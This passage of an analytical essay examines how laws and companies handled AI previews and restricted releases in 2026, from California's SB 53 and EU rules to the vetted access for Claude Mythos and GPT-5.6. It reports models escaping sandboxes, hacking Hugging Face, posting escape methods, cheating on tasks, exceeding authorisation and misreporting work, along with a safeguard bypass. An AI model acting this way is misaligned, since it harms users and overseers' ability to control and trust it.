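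In July 2026 a much more serious incident also fell outside the law. Experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state concluded that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its definition of a serious incident would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information, which is much closer to what a hijacked agent might do than the law's current threshold is.

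On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, tested dangerous models without proper oversight, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

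No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If California wins, companies will have good reason to think that older, broader laws apply to experimental models even where SB 53 requires no report.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is clearer about public previews. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market. Article 3 defines placing on the market as the first supply for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". A free chatbot that a company offers to Europeans to attract customers seems to meet this definition whatever its label.

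The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. For many uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, Article 60 allows such testing before a market launch only if a national authority approves the company's plan. Participants must also give informed consent and be able to withdraw, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The trial may last up to six months and be extended once, for up to six more.

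Most previews of browser agents don't follow these rules, and most probably don't have to, because tasks like booking a trip aren't on the high-risk list. Still, the rules are an example of how the law could define a preview. Claude for Chrome's year under a preview label would barely have fit within the maximum length, but Anthropic set no end date in advance and didn't need an authority's approval to extend the preview.

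Unlike a label, restricting a release to certain countries can postpone duties under the Act. OpenAI first offered Operator only in the United States, so it hadn't yet supplied it to the European market. The delay gave the company time without exposing Europeans to an agent that hadn't met the EU's rules.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, about four months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine the developers of these models. How the Commission would treat a small, invitation-only preview is not yet known.

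### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation after harm, applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software, and its preamble mentions AI systems and programs that run in the cloud.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, including its labelling, so a clear warning could affect what people were entitled to expect. But according to the preamble, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, so a beta label wouldn't be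 a complete defence.

A company also cannot avoid this liability through its terms of service, such as clauses that offer beta features "as is". Any natural person who suffers covered damage can claim, even if they never used the product, which could help outsiders whose messages an agent reads. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, which could apply to a user who had switched off every approval step.

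A company can escape liability for a defect if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A company that has published an attack success rate for its product would find it hard to use this defence for prompt injection.

The directive compensates people only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. Someone could have a claim if an agent permanently deleted their family photos, but probably not if it leaked their email or sent their savings to a thief, because the directive doesn't cover breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own. Those are among the harms that most worry critics of browser agents.

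Courts will also have to decide how much safety people can expect from an agent when every company says that prompt injection remains unsolved. A company could argue that nobody can expect a protection that no product offers. A claimant could reply that the company should then not have given the agent access to the mailbox.

### Tesla's public beta

Regulators have already dealt with a risky beta released to the public, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Beta". The software steers, brakes and turns on city streets while the driver supervises. Tesla gave it to a small group of customers in October 2020. A year later it began admitting drivers according to a safety score calculated from their driving, starting with about 1,000 who had perfect scores. In November 2022 it dropped the score requirement and opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought the feature.

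Tesla's beta label didn't stop the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), from intervening. From 2021 it required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, whether or not the systems were finished. The same year, it objected to confidentiality agreements that could discourage Tesla's testers from reporting safety problems. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because the beta software let them roll slowly through stop signs. In February 2023 it recalled about 363,000 cars after NHTSA found that the software could break traffic laws at intersections and increase the risk of a crash. Tesla fixed both problems with software updates.

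Tesla avoided one set of reports because of the legal category it claimed for its system, rather than the beta label. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California need a permit and must report collisions and the occasions when a human driver takes over. Tesla argued that its system was only driver assistance, since the driver had to supervise at all times. California's Department of Motor Vehicles initially accepted this, then announced in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. OpenAI similarly relied on a category when it claimed that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".

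In 2024 Tesla replaced "Beta" in the name of its Full Self-Driving software with "(Supervised)". The new label describes what drivers have to do, which is more useful to them than a warning that the software is unfinished. Safety questions remained, and that October NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

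NHTSA could act because it already had authority over every car on American roads, access to crash reports, and the power to seek a recall. No US agency has comparable powers over software agents. If a browser agent had a fault as widespread as the one at intersections, its developer would usually decide for itself whether to report it and how soon to fix it.

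## Restricted previews of the most capable models

In 2026 Anthropic used the label "research preview" for three very different releases. It released Claude Cowork to paying subscribers under that label in January, and Claude Duet in October. In April it used the label for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to organisations that Anthropic had approved.

Vetting users of a model like Mythos protects everyone from people who would use it to attack others, unlike a waitlist for a browser agent, which protects the people kept waiting. For such a model, who gets access matters more than how many people do, because one criminal could do more damage than many careless users. Stein-Perlman expected staged release to become more important as models neared this kind of ability.

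Three companies restricted a leading model in 2026.

| Model | Restricted release | Wider release | Days between | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | June 9 | 63 | A successor, with help for hacking blocked |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 | The same models |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 | 13 | The same model |

### Claude Mythos Preview

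Anthropic said in April that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

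The bigger change was that the model could turn flaws into attacks. In a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

Anthropic chose eleven launch partners for Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Meanwhile, it would develop safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs and try them first on a less capable model.

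On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

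### Unapproved access

A handful of people in a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview without authorisation on April 7, the first day of its restricted release, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used leaked details of the company's past practices to guess where the model was located. They still had access about two weeks later, though they reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks. They also reportedly had the model before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

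Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Tech Brew (2026) adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

Anthropic had vetted the organisations it invited, but the group got in through a contractor. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He was right that 50 organisations can include a very large number of people, but his conclusion that China must already have the model was a guess. In June, Anthropic began keeping records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which should make it easier to spot an intruder.

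### Results of the head start

Anthropic published its first results on May 22, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Repairs to open-source software were much slower. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, which by the model's estimate contained 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were that serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

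The May figures came well before the usual 90 days for repairs had passed, but progress was still slow in late summer. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger at that time and counted 202 fixed flaws out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

That percentage makes the project look worse than it was, because Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the findings to anyone. On May 22, the Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws, or about 6%. The ledger marks about 8% of the reported flaws as fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard gives a higher total of 421 patches, which would be about 17%. Garrity couldn't reconcile the two totals, but on either one, most of the reported flaws remained open.

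Companies can fix their own code faster because they don't depend on volunteers. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a security tool that runs on Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic had released publicly. This suggests that some of the defensive work didn't require a restricted model.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the export controls

On June 9 Anthropic released one new model under two names. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. Restricting the model's hacking ability mattered because most of the reported open-source flaws still had no patch.

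Anthropic described the new safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a class of harmful behaviour, without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it had yet to develop strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, nobody else had either. It may have finished its tests that week, but because it had set no measurable threshold in advance, outsiders can't tell what changed.

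Three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including the defenders it had approved for Mythos 5.

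The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 after a 19-day absence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company had an interest in playing down the problem. But if its comparison is right, the government took away a product worldwide over help that attackers could easily get from other models.

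The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first two.

In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Vetted access to hacking abilities seems to have become permanent, unlike a beta, which is supposed to end.

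### GPT-5.6 and government approval

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices made the request, and that a source attributed it to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed customers and the government gave feedback on them.

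OpenAI rated the danger lower than one might expect from the government's request. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found flaws in the Firefox and Chromium browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. It didn't produce a complete attack by itself, so it stayed below OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The preview gave the government time to test the models. OpenAI also used it to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, which approved security teams are well placed to judge. The safeguards included a check that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

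The 13-day preview couldn't have given defenders much of a head start, because maintainers take about two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. OpenAI opened the models to the public on July 9 after the Commerce Department approved the wider release, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.

With GPT-5.6, the government, which had no stake in OpenAI's sales, had a say in when access widened. That hadn't happened with Operator or Claude for Chrome. But the process had no published criteria and no appeal, and critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the government could use it to favour some companies over others. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" licensing regime. OpenAI complied with the government's request but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.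 The public would have had more reason to trust the approval if the government had explained what it tested and what result would have prevented wider access.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that Google withheld the model from the public for the time being because of safety concerns. In July, Google had similarly limited a smaller security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is launching three new AI models, including a security tool*).

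Thirteen days later, Google released Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) says Google was also expanding its cybersecurity partnership, the Fairwind Program, to hundreds more partners. Developers could use Argon at half price until the end of November.

The 13-day delay could have been a safety measure, if Google used it to test safeguards or let defenders start work, or it could have been an ordinary two-step launch. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), presented the wide release as an attempt to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays. To tell which it was, outsiders would need to know which findings during the delay would have led Google to extend it.

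### Objections to vetted access

Many people suspect that calling a model too dangerous to sell is effective marketing. OpenAI faced this criticism over GPT-2 in 2019, and in April 2026 Altman described Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Within weeks, his company had its own restricted security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview (Neowin, 2026), so it evidently also thought that some abilities called for vetting. Willison agreed that such claims build excitement but expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. A claim can be both good publicity and accurate, so independent evidence is more useful. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

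In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since attackers could use a description of an unpatched flaw. It has partly addressed the objection by publishing cryptographic hashes of the descriptions, which are short codes computed from the text. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw, anyone can check that the description matches the code and so must have existed when the code was published.

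Hashes can't show how serious the hidden flaws are, and Claude seems to overrate their severity. Among the ledger entries that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Even at the lower rate, the model found many serious flaws. But a company that cites thousands of critical findings as its reason for restricting a model should use the maintainers' ratings where it has them.

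Vetted access also favours the organisations that get it. Apple, Google and Microsoft could fix their products months before smaller competitors had the same tools, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, could offer customers something their rivals couldn't. Anthropic can reply that fixing its partners' software first protects the most people, because billions depend on it. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and scanned open-source code itself. These are good reasons to start with large companies, but not to stop there. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

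The hardest problem is that competitors catch up. Davies's *Why Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos Preview is too dangerous* reports that an Anthropic researcher told Axios in April that this might take six to 18 months. OpenAI took less than three months. In late June, its GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of the ability to exploit flaws. Around the same time, the Chinese security company 360 announced a tool that it considered equal to Mythos, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

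OpenAI released its model with safeguards, so the release didn't end the defenders' advantage. A downloadable model of the same strength would reduce that advantage far more, because users could remove the safeguards and nobody could withdraw the model. Anthropic's restriction can't prevent such a release. It can only give defenders some time, which doesn't help unless they finish a patch and users install it.

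A long list of unpatched flaws is also a risk, since anyone who stole it would have less need of the model. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them. Judging by its own records, that would do more for security than giving another hundred organisations access to the model to look for new flaws.

### When the danger is the model's own conduct

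On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

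Limiting Astra to a small group of approved customers, as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.6 three months earlier, wouldn't have addressed either failure. Vetting keeps out people with bad intentions, but Astra might exceed its instructions even when working for someone with good intentions. The customers most likely to pass vetting, such as banks and power companies, also have the systems where an agent that exceeds its instructions could do the most harm.

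The second failure would have undermined the trial, because a model's mistakes are harder for participants to notice when it misreports its work.

Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training the model to do better on the tests it had failed might not remove the underlying problem.

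The decision also had no outside check. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson credits OpenAI but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company that makes this decision alone can also choose to release the model, and a competitor with similar test results might do so.

Many models pose both kinds of danger. During testing, an earlier version of Mythos Preview followed instructions to try to escape from a sandbox, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic considered the final version its best-aligned model so far, but warned partners not to leave it unsupervised where it could do harm that is hard to reverse. The warning limited how approved organisations used the model, which vetting couldn't do.

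METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. Checking the names of Sol's first customers did not address the cheating, and the model reached the public within two weeks. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI seemed able to detect such behaviour. OpenAI may have thought Astra's failings were worse than Sol's, or it may have become stricter after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

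Before choosing a restricted preview, a company could ask how much of the danger would remain if every user were honest and competent. Vetting users makes sense for Mythos Preview's hacking ability because most of the danger would disappear, but nearly all of the danger from Astra would remain. OpenAI could still study a model like Astra with its own staff and invited researchers, in a sandbox with no real accounts. The sandbox would need to let OpenAI reverse anything the model did and keep a record the model couldn't alter.
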